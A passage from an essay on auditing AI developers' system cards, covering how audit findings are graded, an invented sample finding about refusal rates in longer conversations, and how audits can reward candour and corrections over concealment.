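| METR's grade | Closest accounting opinion | What the accounting opinion means |
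|---|---|---|
| **Minor** | Unmodified | The accounts are fair |
| **Significant** | Qualified | The accounts are fair except for a stated problem |
| **Critical** | Adverse | The problems are so widespread that the accounts as a whole are not fair |
| **None** | Disclaimer | The auditor couldn't get enough evidence to give an opinion |

The match is loose because accountants give one opinion on a whole set of accounts, while METR grades each issue by its effect on the conclusion. A badly misleading passage might therefore be graded only "significant" if the conclusion is right for other reasons. METR wrote that without outside evidence that the risk was low, it would probably have called some of the problems with Anthropic's argument critical. An auditor checking whether a card misleads should therefore give two grades, one for the effect on the conclusion and one for the effect on what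 readers believe.

If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, citing the accounting standards ISA 705 and AS 3105. But when accountants can't get enough evidence, they normally qualify their opinion or decline to give one, instead of assuming that the missing evidence is unfavorable.

The cautious approach seems better for system cards, because developers without a bad result also refuse access to protect trade secrets. If 90% of developers with a bad result and 60% of the others refuse, those with a bad result are only 1.5 times as likely to refuse. The auditor should report the refusal and list the claims they couldn't check because of it.

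### A model finding

Here is how an auditor might report the refusal rate in the invented card. All the details are fictional.

> **Finding 3: The refusal rate misleads readers about longer conversations**
>
> **Claim:** "On our standard refusal benchmark, the model refused 98% of harmful requests" (summary, page 4).
>
> **Reader and decision:** Our chosen reader is a company deciding whether to build a tutoring service with the model. Before we saw any unpublished results, we decided that a difference of five percentage points would be material.
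>
> **Evidence:** The benchmark contains only single messages in English. Eleven days before publication, the developer's staff recorded a refusal rate of 71% in longer conversations. We then held 200 longer conversations with the released model, each containing one harmful request. It refused 146 (73%, 95% confidence interval 66% to 79%).
>
> **Conclusion:** The claim is true but misleading, because a reasonable reader would expect a similar refusal rate in ordinary use, including long conversations. We did not investigate whether anyone intended to mislead.
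>
> **Grades:** We grade the finding Significant for the card's conclusion that the model is fit for general release, and Critical for what our chosen reader would believe.
>
> **Assurance (AAL-2):** We worked for four months, read samples of the test logs and interviewed nine employees. We did not see internal messages. This finding applies to version 2.1 with the filters in use on 3 March, and expires if either changes.
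>
> **Company's reply:** "The longer test was experimental, and we ran it on a version from two weeks before release."
>
> **Our response:** We accept that the 71% is for an earlier version, which is why we tested the released one. The result was similar.
>
> **Proposed correction:** "In single English messages, the model refused 98% of harmful requests. In longer conversations, an earlier version refused 71%, and an outside auditor measured 73% for the released version."

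The auditor writes "misleading" rather than "concealed" because the evidence doesn't show what anyone intended. The auditor also quotes the company's reply in full, so readers can decide whether calling the test experimental is a good excuse.

The two grades differ because general release may still be justified at a 73% refusal rate in longer conversations, depending on how harmful the requests are. If the developer had called the model suitable for schools, the first grade would probably be critical too.

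The correction belongs in the summary, where readers saw the 98%, with a date and a link to the original wording. If the developer puts it only in a changelog, most people who relied on the first figure will never find it.

Giving the developer time to reply also delays the warning. METR sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements on 25 March 2026, a draft review on 14 April and two near-final versions on 27 April, then published on 8 May. A tutoring company could easily sign a contract in the 44 days between the first list and publication. When people are already relying on a misleading claim, the auditor could give the developer a few days to correct it and take longer over the rest of the report.

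If the developer corrects the card before the audit comes out, the auditor should still publish the finding on the original text and then describe the correction, much as METR (2026) did with its two reviews.

### Do audits punish candour?

A developer that publishes more gives an auditor more to criticise. Anthropic, for example, would have given an auditor less to criticise if it had published only the unanimous final result of its staff survey and not the first answers.

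Part of this problem comes from counting misleading claims without reporting how many claims were checked. Suppose one developer makes 300 claims, six of them misleading, and another makes 20, two of them misleading. The first has three times as many findings against it, but only 2% of its claims are misleading, compared with 10% for the second. Auditors should therefore publish the number of claims they checked. They should also list material omissions separately, because otherwise the second developer would escape criticism for what it chose not to discuss.

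The incentive to hide a bad result is harder to remove. Suppose publishing the 71% would cost the developer $2 million in lost sales, while being caught hiding it would cost $10 million. Hiding it pays if the chance of discovery is below 20%. An auditor who repeats 20 of 200 tests has only a 10% chance of finding a single bad result, so the developer would still gain by hiding it. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would barely change that incentive.

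If the auditor and the public treat a published weakness as harshly as a hidden one, the incentive to hide weaknesses gets much stronger. A published weakness then costs $10 million, and a hidden one costs the same only if it is discovered, so hiding is less expensive on average whenever the chance of discovery is below 100%. An auditor who finds a weakness clearly disclosed in the right place therefore shouldn't record it as a misleading claim, even if the weakness is serious.

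A developer can also avoid the problem by never running the test. The best remedy is minimum content rules that name the test and require the developer either to report a result or to state that it has none. Staufer and colleagues score audit reports on a similar principle, giving full marks to a report that discloses that nobody reviewed it. Current laws are weaker. SB 53 requires only summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, so a developer can comply without ever measuring refusals in longer conversations.

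Good-faith exceptions, such as the one in SB 53, should make developers that publish honestly and get something wrong less afraid of a fine. They can't prevent bad publicity or lost customers.

Anthropic's August correction illustrates why credit for corrections matters. Anthropic raised its February risk rating because of a gap on its contractors' feedback platforms, and warned that it was now more likely to have other problems it didn't know about. The Next Web noted that it was unusual for one safety report to correct an earlier one. But the headline was about 133 million contractor chats without bioweapon filters, and a company that kept quiet about a similar gap would have avoided such a headline.

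An auditor can encourage developers to correct mistakes by recording a corrected defect as "corrected by the developer" and leaving it out of the overall grade. Without conditions, a developer could publish a flattering figure for launch day and correct it a month later, when few people are still reading. To qualify, the developer should have found the mistake before the auditor raised it, corrected it within days of confirming it, and made the correction as prominent as the original claim. The auditor can check the timing against internal records. For the invented developer, the correction period would start when its staff recorded the 71%, eleven days before the card came out.
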